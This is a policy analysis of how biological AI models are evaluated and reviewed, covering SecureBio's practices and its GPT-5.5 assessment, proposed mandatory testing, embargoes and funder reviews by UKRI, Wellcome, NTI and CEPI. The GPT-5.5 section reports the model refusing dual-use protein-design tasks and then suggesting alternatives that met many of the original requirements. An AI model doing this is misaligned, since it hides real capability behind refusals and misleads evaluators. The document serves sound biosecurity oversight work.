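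### The AEF-1 standard and SecureBio's principles

SecureBio and other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, developed a standard for themselves called AEF-1. SecureBio has published an account of how it meets the standard, along with some extra rules of its own.

The standard covers payment under conflicts of interest. SecureBio asks some for-profit developers to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no money for other assessments. It promises to disclose the funding, or the lack of it, in every public report. It refuses any payment that depends on the results and does not let developers control its research. These rules deal with the most obvious ways to buy a favourable review, but a developer that dislikes a report can still decide not to invite SecureBio back.

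SecureBio asks the developer for a version of the model as close as possible to the one it will deploy. It also asks for one without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. SecureBio reports which versions it received and says publicly if its access was too limited to judge something important. But the developer can refuse these requests.

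Biological models usually have no refusals to switch off, so an evaluator would need a different kind of access. If the developer plans to release open weights, the closest equivalent is permission to fine-tune the model before release, since anyone will be able to do so afterwards. The evaluator would also need to know what was in the training data.

The rules on publication are stronger. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. The developer sees a report in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but cannot remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone cause harm. When it removes anything, it states whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

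SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's when it considers disclosure appropriate. Readers therefore cannot tell whether it has assessed a model without publishing a report. A public list of every assessment it starts would solve the problem without revealing any findings.

An evaluator's own rules cannot oblige a developer to do anything with the results.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

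SecureBio's report on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 shows what an evaluator can do under these conditions. SecureBio's team had access to two unreleased versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off. The team gave the model four sets of expert-level questions and two sets of tasks that required it to use other software, and tested whether it refused the right requests. Three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours questioning the model.

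The newer version outscored every human expert who had taken SecureBio's virology test. In ABLE, one of the sets of software tasks, the language model has to plan and carry out a protein design project with a dual-use goal, using specialised biological models such as ProteinMPNN and AlphaFold 3. GPT-5.5 refused many of these tasks but sometimes then suggested a supposedly safer alternative that met many of the original requirements, so counting refusals alone would have made the model look safer than it was. ABLE measures how well a language model operates biological tools, but it does not measure how dangerous the tools themselves are.

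Readers learn much more from this report than from the paragraph about PST's three experts. SecureBio gives the dates of access, the versions tested, the scores with margins of error, and the experts' fields. It also admits that the team did not systematically try to break the safeguards and so could not tell whether they would stop a determined user.

SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan sophisticated work "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". It did not say whether OpenAI should release the model, and it had no power to extend its week of access or delay the release until someone had tested the safeguards properly. As a precaution, OpenAI later treated GPT-5.5 as having crossed its lower biological threshold, but outsiders cannot tell from the report whether SecureBio's assessment influenced that decision.

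### Mandatory tests for a narrow class of models

Bloomfield and colleagues propose letting a US federal agency require an independent evaluation of certain advanced biological models before release, and impose safety measures if necessary. The rule would apply to companies and universities, regardless of who funded the work. They cite as a precedent the ethical standards that the US drug regulator enforces for clinical trials, including those run by private companies.

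Two kinds of model would need an evaluation. The first is trained on very large amounts of biological data with, for example, more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The second is trained with less computing power but on especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new measurements that link a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread.

The first criterion would probably catch no biological model released so far, since even Evo 2 falls far short of it. In practice, the data criterion would decide which models the rule covers. That criterion would probably cover the university group, which made its own measurements of how well variants of a virus infect human cells, as long as the virus could cause a pandemic. It would miss an equally accurate model trained on public genomes.

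Officials would design the tests with experts in machine learning, infectious disease, ethics and biosecurity. Instead of running a dangerous test, evaluators might check whether an AI-controlled laboratory robot can make a benign pathogen, with a threshold based on the share of steps it completes without human help. Bloomfield and colleagues want officials to presume openness when deciding whether to restrict a model.

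The proposal addresses most of the weaknesses of voluntary testing because the developer would not control the choice of evaluator, the scope or the response to a bad result. It would need an act of Congress and an agency with enough staff to work quickly. A US law would also cover only part of the field. Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications on biological models and found that 58% had a US author, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computing power. A US rule would therefore have reached most of the largest models in 2024, but far fewer of the small ones, which can be just as worrying if their data is sensitive.

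### A standard government test suite

An agency with this power would still need tests to run. In December 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where several of Bloomfield's co-authors work, asked the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, to develop a standard suite of tests for capabilities of concern. The center's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024) proposed that the government or a third party offer the suite, so that developers would not each have to invent their own.

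The center also wanted tools that could detect sensitive data in a training set. Evaluators could use them to check claims such as Arc's statement that it had left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. Outsiders mostly have to trust such claims unless the developer publishes the data.

The suite could begin with ProteinGym, which has 217 datasets of laboratory measurements. ESM3's developers used it to show that their data filtering weakened the model's predictions for viral proteins without unduly harming its predictions for other proteins. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended similar tests for other models that can generate sequences or structures.

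ProteinGym is public, so a developer could train a model on the answers. SecureBio keeps some of its questions private to guard against this. A government test suite would need unpublished measurements for the same reason, but biosecurity experts want to protect data such as unpublished measurements of dangerous viruses.

The center would also examine more models than Bloomfield and colleagues would. A model would qualify for scrutiny if it was trained on highly sensitive data, used more than 10²³ computing operations, or had a capability of concern according to its developer. Evo 2 would meet the computing threshold. Scientists who want others to use their model have good reason to advertise what it does well, so relying on developers' claims may be reasonable.

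Curtis and colleagues answered the same government request and argued that no single evaluation could suit all biological models. But they also proposed that federal agencies develop standardised toolkits, and the center acknowledged that its first tests would not apply to every model. The two submissions differ mainly on how much of the field one suite of tests could cover.

### An embargo with published exit criteria

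Tests take time, and a developer with a finished model may not want to wait. *The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes an embargo, a period in which the developer holds a model back while outsiders evaluate it and strengthen defences against misuse. The trigger would be a specific ability shown in testing, such as bypassing a safeguard, rather than the model's name or brand. Published exit criteria would set out what had to happen before release, such as a completed audit or a public explanation of the remaining risk.

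*The time window before biological AI spreads* takes its main example from cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners before any wider release, and says they found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Biology has no equivalent of a quick software patch, and the relevant experts are scattered across universities, hospitals, public-health laboratories and DNA synthesis companies. The article therefore recommends giving access to a wide range of institutions, including some outside the developer's country. It also recommends that developers publish conflict-of-interest rules, audit procedures and results, in a form that does not help attackers.

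An embargo would be especially valuable for open-weight models, because outsiders could find a problem while the developer could still withhold the weights. But the trigger assumes that someone has already tested the model, and at a university that would usually be the developer. The article also does not explain what would make an unwilling developer comply. It suggests starting with pilots, one of which would examine how a model strains DNA screening and how screening companies could respond. The article warns that a developer could misuse the pause to avoid liability or to make important decisions out of public view.

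### Liability protection in return for testing

SecureBio proposes that the US government reward developers for accepting tests. The government would require independent biological evaluations of any AI model it buys or uses. It would also protect developers from liability if they submitted their models for testing and addressed the risks evaluators found. Developers who feared a lawsuit after an attack would then have a reason to test early.

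To earn the protection under this plan, a developer would have to both undergo testing and act on the findings. Much would depend on who decides whether the developer has done enough. If developers could choose among several approved evaluators, they would have a reason to pick the least demanding one, and the victims of a later attack might lose their claim because of a weak test. The same problem could arise under a related idea that Virginia is studying, in which developers would voluntarily submit their systems to expert bodies and receive a seal of approval if they met safety benchmarks.

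SecureBio stands to gain from this proposal because it carries out the kind of test the government would require. The proposal may still be sound, but SecureBio's interest is a reason to want support from people who would not gain from it.

The incentives would be weak for most biological models. A university group that gives its model away does not depend on government purchases and may not expect anyone to sue. A startup that sells commercial licences, as ESM3's developer did, would have more reason to take part.

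The table compares these proposals with SecureBio's current practice.

| Approach | Who tests the model | Who sets the scope | What follows from a worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's current practice | SecureBio, with the developer's agreement | SecureBio, within the access it receives | The developer decides |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Independent evaluators, under a federal agency | Officials and outside experts | The agency can impose safety measures |
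| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Evaluators using a government or third-party suite | The designers of the suite | A decision-making process that the center says is still needed |
| *The time window before biological AI spreads* | Independent auditors and other invited institutions | A written plan at the start of the embargo | Release waits until a named authority accepts that the developer has met the exit criteria |
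| SecureBio's liability proposal | Independent evaluators | Standardised tests | The developer must address the risk to receive protection |

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, whose mission is to use AI to improve biosecurity. The lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the government text republished in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. It will start by working on earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments, neither of which involves checking a developer's model before release.

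The lab's remit could still grow. Hindustan Times reports that it has a second objective, to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, and this goes beyond the government's stated first priorities. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* notes that details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge. The same funding package includes another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which already tests advanced models, so the government probably expects most testing to stay there.

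The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, so it could require a developer to submit a model or delay a release only if a law or contract gave it that power.

The plans include specialised biological models, but as research tools. Basecamp Research, a British life sciences company, will give the lab access to its biological AI models, and Google DeepMind will seek to provide access to its specialised science models. Using these models could give the lab's staff some of the skills an evaluator needs.

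If OpenAI and Anthropic provide everything they have offered, they will supply two-thirds of the £300 million. Their contributions are computing and model credits, access to models and technical support, so the lab cannot spend most of the £300 million on salaries or on another company's products. This matters little while the lab is developing vaccines, but if it began to evaluate OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, it would be judging companies that could disrupt its other research by withdrawing support. It would find it easier to criticise a university's model than one from Google DeepMind or Basecamp, which are also its partners.

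Government and industry also have close personal links. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to advise the prime minister on AI. If the lab took on evaluation, it would need rules at least as strict as SecureBio's and funding for that work from sources other than the companies it was testing.

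### Cost to universities and the shortage of evaluators

University groups might worry about the cost of an outside test. The Johns Hopkins suite would spare them the work of designing one, and Bloomfield and colleagues want the government to fund the oversight process adequately. A computer-based test, once built, should be cheap to run on a small model, and some useful models are tiny. Curtis and colleagues point out that GEMME, one of the best models for predicting the effects of mutations on viral proteins, trains on an ordinary laptop in minutes. Checking a model's designs in a laboratory would cost far more and could be dangerous.

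Managing access to a model after a bad test result may cost more than the test itself, and most academic groups cannot afford it. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the US engineering biology consortium EBRC, Rivera (2025) adds that developers may not be equipped to judge which users to trust. Curtis and colleagues warn that if a small group had to restrict its model but lacked the means, the model might become unavailable to everyone. Their warning is an objection to restricting access and applies much less to testing. Rivera suggests that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories could host high-risk models for groups that cannot.

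The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix with money. Experience with language models transfers only partly, since biological models need different tests.

The people who do this work also write many of its standards. SecureBio helped to develop AEF-1, and two of its staff co-wrote STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues. Evaluators are well placed to write good standards, but this leaves few people who could check their work. Shared guidance may help newcomers, and UK AISI reports that an international network has completed its first best-practice document to support outside evaluators.

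Evaluators could also save time by not testing most models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggests that reviewers first judge each model's risk without running it, then test only the models that look worrying.

### Leaks of sensitive findings

An evaluator who finds a dangerous capability has to keep the details secure. This becomes harder as more institutions take part, which is a drawback of the broad access that *The time window before biological AI spreads* recommends. A smaller group could protect the details more easily, but it might lack expertise, and outsiders would have less reason to trust its results.

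SecureBio's practices show how an evaluator can limit the danger. It gives companies only summary scores on its private tests and withholds the answers, so that developers cannot train their models on specific tasks. It also inserts canary strings, distinctive text that helps it detect whether a test has leaked. To decide which findings are too hazardous to publish, it uses a list of requests it thinks AI models should refuse, or consults academics, civil society groups and governments.

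A university group would also worry about giving outsiders an unpublished model that competitors might want. A confidentiality agreement could protect the group's work, as long as it did not let the group suppress the evaluators' findings.

These precautions achieve little for a model with open weights unless the findings lead the developer to change or restrict it before release.

### The burden on useful research

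Rivera worries that safeguards against poorly defined dangers could slow work on vaccines, agriculture and medicine. AlphaFold 3 is one of the paper's examples. When Google DeepMind first offered it through a server, users could submit only ten jobs a day and choose only from a fixed set of small molecules, and the journal's peer reviewers could not see the code. Scientists had already spent time recreating AlphaFold 2 as an open model called OpenFold. Rivera therefore wants federal agencies to work out who might misuse a biological model, and how, before developers have to restrict access.

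Rivera also gives an example of why computing power is a poor way to choose models for review. AlphaFold 3 took about 1.38 × 10²³ operations to train, which would have put it above the biological threshold in the revoked 2023 US order. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, took about 2.14 × 10²⁰, roughly 1/650 as much. Yet designing new proteins could be more dangerous than predicting the structures of existing ones.

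These arguments do not rule out independent evaluation. Rivera accepts that a design is harmless until someone makes it, but thinks identifying a threat at the design stage is more effective than waiting for physical harm. The paper recommends narrowly defining the computer-based pathogen research that would need extra review, including review before a model's release. The US dual-use policy of July 2026 did not adopt the idea.

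Rivera and Bloomfield et al. both support review of a narrow class of models, but disagree about timing. Rivera would define the threats first, to avoid burdening harmless work. Bloomfield et al. would set up the system before anyone is sure that dangerous capabilities exist, partly because such capabilities may appear with little warning.

### What protein designers told Rosetta Commons

The Rosetta Commons survey of November 2024 offers some evidence about how scientists view oversight, though its questions covered limits on access rather than outside evaluation. About three-quarters of the responses came from a conference in Denmark, where attendees could scan a code on a screen to open the two-minute survey. Most respondents were therefore European, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

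Curtis and colleagues found that opinions varied widely on whether safety or security concerns can sometimes justify limiting access to protein design tools. About half of respondents had seen at least one published article whose safety or security implications worried them. In written comments, some feared that efforts to reduce risk could unduly constrain research.

Google DeepMind withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, a model that predicts the effects of mutations on human proteins, saying it wanted to prevent unsafe uses. Some scientists doubted that this was its only reason. An independent evaluator could address such doubts by checking a developer's case for restricting a model as well as its case for releasing one. If the evaluator found little risk, scientists would have a stronger argument for access.

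Curtis and colleagues support evaluation if it concentrates on the few models most likely to have worrying capabilities, measures how much a model adds to existing tools, and involves scientists in its design. They also suggest expert advice during planning and public commitments to an evaluation plan before testing begins. The survey's published questions did not cover whether protein designers would accept an evaluator with the power to delay a release.

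## Proposals for review required by funders

An independent evaluator usually sees a model only after it has been built. A research funder can intervene earlier by refusing a grant or attaching conditions to it, and needs no new law to do so. Hanke and colleagues consider the funding stage a good point of control because the developers of many biological AI models know the model's purpose from the start. EVEScape's developers set out to predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity, so anyone who read their plans could have seen the potential for misuse. By contrast, companies that build large language models may discover only through testing that a model can help plan a biological attack.

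A proposal offers less evidence than a finished model, because reviewers cannot measure how well an untrained model predicts anything and some projects will fall short of their aims. But developers have more options at this stage. They can leave data out without retraining the model, narrow the project's aim, or budget for managed access.

Funders can also compare the developer's risk review with its case for the model's importance. A group that promises a major advance in predicting viral mutations will find it hard to argue in the same proposal that the model would give an attacker nothing new.

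### Which proposals need a review

Hanke and colleagues propose a risk–benefit review in five parts: a trigger, a risk review, a benefit review, a combined assessment, and mitigation proportionate to the risk. They describe what reviewers should consider but set no numerical scores or cut-offs, which they say experts still have to develop.

Suppose the university group had applied for a grant before measuring its viral variants or training its model, with a plan to publish the data, code and weights.

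A proposal triggers a review if the developer can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern, or if the training data fall into Biosecurity Data Levels 1 to 4. The group's measurements probably belong in Level 3, which would be enough to trigger a review. Without the data criterion, reviewers would have to judge whether ranking variants counts as a capability of concern and how likely the model is to work. Hanke and colleagues make the second judgment easier by telling developers to assume that they will succeed.

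The data criterion needs less judgement, but it could cover far more models than intended. Standard protein databases include viral proteins, some of which would count as Level 1 data. Under a literal reading, many ordinary protein models could therefore need review, including some for designing industrial enzymes. Hanke and colleagues expect only a small fraction of models to need review, and warn that a broad trigger would slow harmless research. A funder could set the threshold at Level 2 instead, but would then have to rely on the capability criterion to identify a virus model trained only on public genomes.

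### Scoring the risks and benefits

Some features of the group's proposal would raise its risk score. The model might have more than one capability of concern. The measurements are new, so existing models have probably not learned from them. The group plans to release everything. But the model covers only one virus, and Hanke and colleagues would give a higher score to one that worked across many pathogens.

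Reviewers would have to decide how much weight each feature deserves. For example, they might disagree about whether high accuracy on one dangerous virus is riskier than moderate accuracy on 50. They would also have to guess whether the model will outperform those already available, which is hard to know before anyone has trained it.

Keeping the weights private would lower the score, but the size of the reduction is also a matter of judgement. Hanke and colleagues point out that if the training data and code are public, someone could retrain the model, perhaps with help from an AI agent. The group's decision to publish its measurements could therefore matter as much as its decision about the weights.

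For the benefit review, Hanke and colleagues borrow from a 2025 RAND tool for laboratory research. Reviewers would consider whether the model could improve vaccines, treatments, diagnostics or early warning of outbreaks, how soon it might do so, and how much it would add to existing methods. They would also ask whether a less worrying project could achieve similar benefits. The group might argue that its model would help vaccine makers prepare for new variants, while a reviewer might reply that a model of a harmless relative of the pathogen would be nearly as useful.

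Assessing benefits is the least developed part of the framework. Hanke and colleagues found no existing method for doing this with biological AI models. They want developers to show a clear public health use in the near term, which the university group could probably do. The developers of a broad genome model would find it harder, because much of the benefit would come from uses that other scientists have not thought of yet. A strict reviewer could end up favouring narrow virus models over basic research tools, even though the narrow models may be more dangerous.

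### Combining the scores

Hanke and colleagues want reviewers to combine the two results into a composite score that allows for qualitative considerations. They give no formula, and the choice of formula could decide the outcome.

Suppose reviewers score risk and benefit from 0 to 10, then subtract risk from benefit. A proposal that gets 8 for both ties with one that gets 2 for both, although only the first might contribute to a pandemic. Under this method, a large enough benefit can justify any risk. A funder more worried about catastrophe could instead set a maximum risk of, say, 6, and require changes to any project above it, however great the benefits. But this limit could block a model that would save many lives.

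### Choosing the mitigation

If the combined assessment shows a substantial risk, reviewers recommend safeguards. They can advise against building a model, but Hanke and colleagues treat this as a last resort for models that would greatly help attackers, offer little benefit and have no adequate safeguard.

Hanke and colleagues consider early review especially suited to recommending data exclusion, an inexpensive safeguard. But excluding data would be of little use to the university group, because the measurements that make its model risky are also the reason for building it. Funders can best foresee the risks of models built for a specific purpose, but some of those models would be useless without the sensitive data. A broad model such as Evo 2 remains useful for many other purposes without data on human viruses, but its abilities are harder to foresee.

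Managed access would suit the group's model better. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) proposes several tiers of access based on a tool's risk and gives guidance on deciding which users are legitimate and verifying their identities. The reviewers would still have to choose the model's tier.

They could also postpone part of the decision. Hanke and colleagues suggest if–then commitments, in which a developer agrees before training what it will do if a test gives a particular result. The group's promise of managed access above a correlation of 0.6 could be one such commitment. Writing it into the grant would let the funder enforce it by withholding the last payment or refusing future applications if the group broke the promise.

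### British funders

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's public research funder, already expects applicants to think about misuse. In 2025 its councils for biological and medical research revised a 2015 policy on misuse, partly because of advances in AI, according to UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*. Hanke and colleagues found little information on how UKRI would put the revised policy into practice.

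UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* gives more detail. It was updated on 2 June 2026, the day after their article appeared, and covers all UKRI-funded research. Its examples of work open to misuse include AI-based research on pathogens and unrestricted access to predictive tools, so the university group's plan to publish its weights would plausibly count. Before awarding a grant, UKRI may seek further expert advice, require a formal risk assessment, or make funding conditional on review by a local safety committee or another suitable body. It can also reserve the right to check on risk management during the project.

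Independence is the weak point. Applicants must weigh the risks and benefits when they plan a project, but UKRI only encourages them to get independent advice. It does not give projects formal ethical clearance and leaves detailed scrutiny to the organisation doing the research. Much of the review therefore falls to the developer's own university, whose biosafety committee may never have assessed an AI model.

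Wellcome, a British charitable foundation that funds health research, is firmer on this point. Its *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* covers computational and AI research that could pose such risks. The policy requires researchers to assess a project's risks before starting and to seek independent expert advice on managing them. But a local biosafety committee can provide this advice, so the same lack of expertise could arise. The policy does not include a separate test for AI models or specify what result would stop a project.

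Wellcome also lists computer models among the lower-risk alternatives that applicants should consider before doing a dangerous experiment. Replacing an experiment with a model helps prevent accidents, such as a technician being infected, but it can increase the risk of misuse if the developer then lets anyone download the model.

### The International Bio Funders Compact

In June 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, launched a pledge for funders. Those who sign NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* promise to review biosafety and biosecurity before awarding money and to check afterwards that researchers follow good practice. They also promise to put a person or team in charge of this work, write a plan for carrying it out and share what they learn.

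The Compact's original signatories were CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, which also commissioned Epoch AI's database of biological models. In August 2026 NTI's website still listed only those three. NTI acknowledges that most funders do no rigorous biosecurity review and that they have no agreed method for one.

NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026) was meant to help supply that method. To save time, a funder applies it only to proposals that have already done well on scientific merit. The funder screens out the low-risk ones, then assesses the rest in detail and decides what precautions to require. Research that could cause widespread harm should go ahead only if it promises substantial near-term public health benefits and no safer project could achieve the same ends.

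The first screening question is whether the research is entirely computational. If it is, NTI tells funders to use other guidelines because its own are still under development. NTI also excludes AI-enabled design that could lead to physical products such as engineered organisms, and plans a separate framework for it. The university group's virus experiments would get a detailed assessment, but a group that trained a similar model on public genomes would be screened out at the first question.

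The Compact does not cover computational research, although funders discussed the risks of AI design tools at a meeting in May 2025. They stressed both responsible use and fair access, according to NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices*. Hanke and colleagues want the Compact to include computational research and to attract more funders.

Under the guidance, researchers need a plan to pause and notify the funder if they get an unexpected result with serious consequences. This requirement would already suit AI models. For a model, such a result might be good predictions for a family of viruses that its developers never meant it to cover.

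The Global Risk Index's first main recommendation is that funders and developers use its scoring rubrics before they fund or build a tool. Hanke and colleagues point out that the rubrics were written for existing tools and that no one has yet explored how useful they are for proposals. A funder could score a model's intended capabilities but would have to guess at its maturity, which also counts towards the index's composite score.

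### CEPI's review of AI tools

CEPI is the clearest example of a funder that requires review of AI models as a condition of funding. Applicants who want to develop an AI tool must assess its risks and describe their safeguards, using CEPI's *AI tool risk identification* (2026). The requirement covers biological AI models, language models, and systems that combine the two. In a separate form for grant recipients, CEPI (2026) extends the requirement to anyone who uses or develops AI to predict or modify viral sequences.

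Applicants rate how much the tool would help an expert cause harm, how much it would help a non-expert, how independently it operates, and how its benefits compare with its risks. They also justify any plan to release the tool publicly and describe safeguards such as data exclusion and outside testing. CEPI refers applicants to the Global Risk Index for examples of worrying capabilities, so at least one funder has begun to follow the index's advice.

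CEPI's biosecurity and scientific staff then review the answers. They can accept the project, agree to it in principle with extra oversight, refer it for further review, ask for more information or reject it. CEPI may also require a third party to evaluate a tool whose risk is high or uncertain, or require managed access. It may pay for the precautions, which would help university groups that could not afford them.

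This is a real external check, because an applicant who ignores it can lose the grant. But it begins with the applicant's own scores, and CEPI does not specify how to combine them or what total should lead to rejection. The table uses invented scores and a simple average to show how this could affect the university group. Higher numbers mean more risk.

| Item in CEPI's final rating | Group makes its own measurements | Group uses only public data |
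|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work involved | 5 | 1 |
| Increases likelihood of harm | 3 | 3 |
| Lowers the barrier to harm | 2 | 2 |
| Level of autonomy | 1 | 1 |
| Benefit compared with risk | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The two models in this example are equally useful to an attacker, but the second gets a lower average because it involves no laboratory work. The lower average is reasonable as a rating of the whole project, since experiments can cause accidents, but misleading as a rating of the model. Public release has no row of its own, although it could greatly affect the risk. CEPI's reviewers can correct for both problems by reading the written answers, so the outcome depends heavily on their judgement.

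The process is also new. Shallcross and Hebbeler write in *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight* that CEPI would apply its first biosecurity policy to new grant recipients, then include it in a wider code for partners in mid-2026. There appear to be no published figures on how many AI projects CEPI has reviewed, changed or rejected.

### Funders' expertise and interests

Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that funders may not have staff who can review a biological AI model. Large funders could share a panel of specialists, but a small foundation that supports one or two models a year has little reason to hire any. It might rely on the applicant's explanation, which would turn the process back into self-review.

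Funders also want their projects to succeed. CEPI describes itself as a leading proponent of AI for vaccine development and is building its own AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. It has brought in outside experts and is working with RAND to identify ways someone could misuse the platform. This is a sensible precaution, but CEPI still has an interest in concluding that such tools can be safe. An institute that pays for its own models has a more direct conflict, because it is both funder and developer. Hanke and colleagues name the Arc Institute and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub as developers that should test a review process, and both would probably need outsiders to make it independent.

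Before awarding a grant, a funder usually has a weaker conflict of interest than the developer. The funder can choose another good proposal, while the applicant may have spent months on this one. The conflict grows once the money is spent, because a restricted or abandoned model then looks like a failed investment. Funders therefore have good reason to agree on conditions before the award.

### Models that funders could miss

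A principal investigator who expects extra work or a refusal may not flag a model for review. UKRI tries to reduce this fear by promising that declaring a risk will not count against an application, and it says it will fund risky research that has suitable safeguards and oversight. It also made structured questions on ethics and other policies mandatory for research grants and fellowships from May 2026. According to UKRI's *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*, applicants now have to consider how someone could misuse their work and what they will do about it, though they can mark the detailed questions as not relevant.

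Applicants would find it harder to avoid questions about data than questions about risk. An investigator who sincerely believes that a model is harmless would still have to say whether they plan to train it on measurements of a human virus. A funder could check that answer against the rest of the proposal without deciding how dangerous the model is.

Broad foundation models, which developers train for many possible uses, are harder to assess in advance. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that these models' worrying abilities are less apparent, and suggest considering how easily someone could add one by fine-tuning. Teran reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks, although fine-tuning may close the gap. For now, the models that funders can assess most easily may also be the more capable ones at a given task. If fine-tuning does close the gap,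 a review based on a model's stated purpose will miss more of the risk.

Some models never appear in a grant proposal. A scientist can fine-tune an existing model during another project, and a small model may need only a laptop. Funders could require researchers to report such work. UKRI already expects grant holders to report significant new risks, and CEPI requires updates when its grant recipients' assessment of an AI tool changes. Both rules depend on the researcher noticing that the risk has changed.

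Privately financed models are the largest gap in review required by funders, because a company that pays for a model from sales or investment has no grant to lose. Teran expects commercial investment to shift some innovation from universities to industry, and reports that companies increasingly rely on private data. Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, two firms that use AI to design drugs, do not give outsiders access to their latest models. This makes it harder for outsiders to misuse the models, but also harder for them to learn what the models can do. Investors could impose the same conditions as grant-makers, and NTI includes them among the private funders that need better safeguards. But an investor who demanded a slow review might lose the deal to one who did not.

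Funder review would therefore cover the universities that build most biological AI models much better than it covers companies.

### Two reviewers, shared examples and a registry

Hanke and colleagues recognise that different experts could interpret "reasonably anticipated" differently, and propose several ways to make reviews more consistent.

At least two independent reviewers should assess each case. This would reveal some disagreements that a single review would miss, but two people are a small sample. If a quarter of all experts would object to a project, two reviewers chosen at random would both accept it 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). Hanke and colleagues do not specify how to resolve disagreements. A funder could bring in a third reviewer or follow the more cautious of the first two, but the second option would reject more harmless projects.

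Anchoring examples are sample cases that show reviewers what a particular score means. A funder might use EVEScape to illustrate a high risk and a model of soil bacteria to illustrate a low one. Reviewers could then compare the university group's proposal with both. This should bring reviewers' scores closer together, but badly chosen examples could lead them all to the same wrong score. Funders would also have to update the examples, because a model that exceeds the state of the art this year may be ordinary in three years. Few real reviews exist, so Hanke and colleagues suggest working through hypothetical cases and the histories of existing models.

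They also propose an anonymised registry of decisions, where reviewers could see how others had handled similar models and what safeguards they had required. Researchers could use it to measure how often reviewers agree and to revise criteria that cause frequent disputes. For this to work, the registry would need to record each reviewer's original score as well as the final decision. It would also need to include rejected proposals, or reviewers would learn only from approved ones.

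Anonymity would be difficult in such a small field. Once a university group published its paper, readers might recognize the group from an entry about a model that predicts how mutations in one viral protein affect infection. Removing the virus, the protein and the type of prediction would protect the group but leave other reviewers with little to compare. Funders could keep a detailed version for approved reviewers and publish a shorter one, as some developers do with sensitive results.

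The registry would be more useful for consistency than for independence. It could show that funders treat similar models differently, but an anonymous record would not show whether reviewers had ties to applicants. It might also not show that a group had taken a rejected proposal to a more lenient funder. A confidential record linking repeat applications would reveal this only if the second funder took part in the registry and checked it before awarding money.
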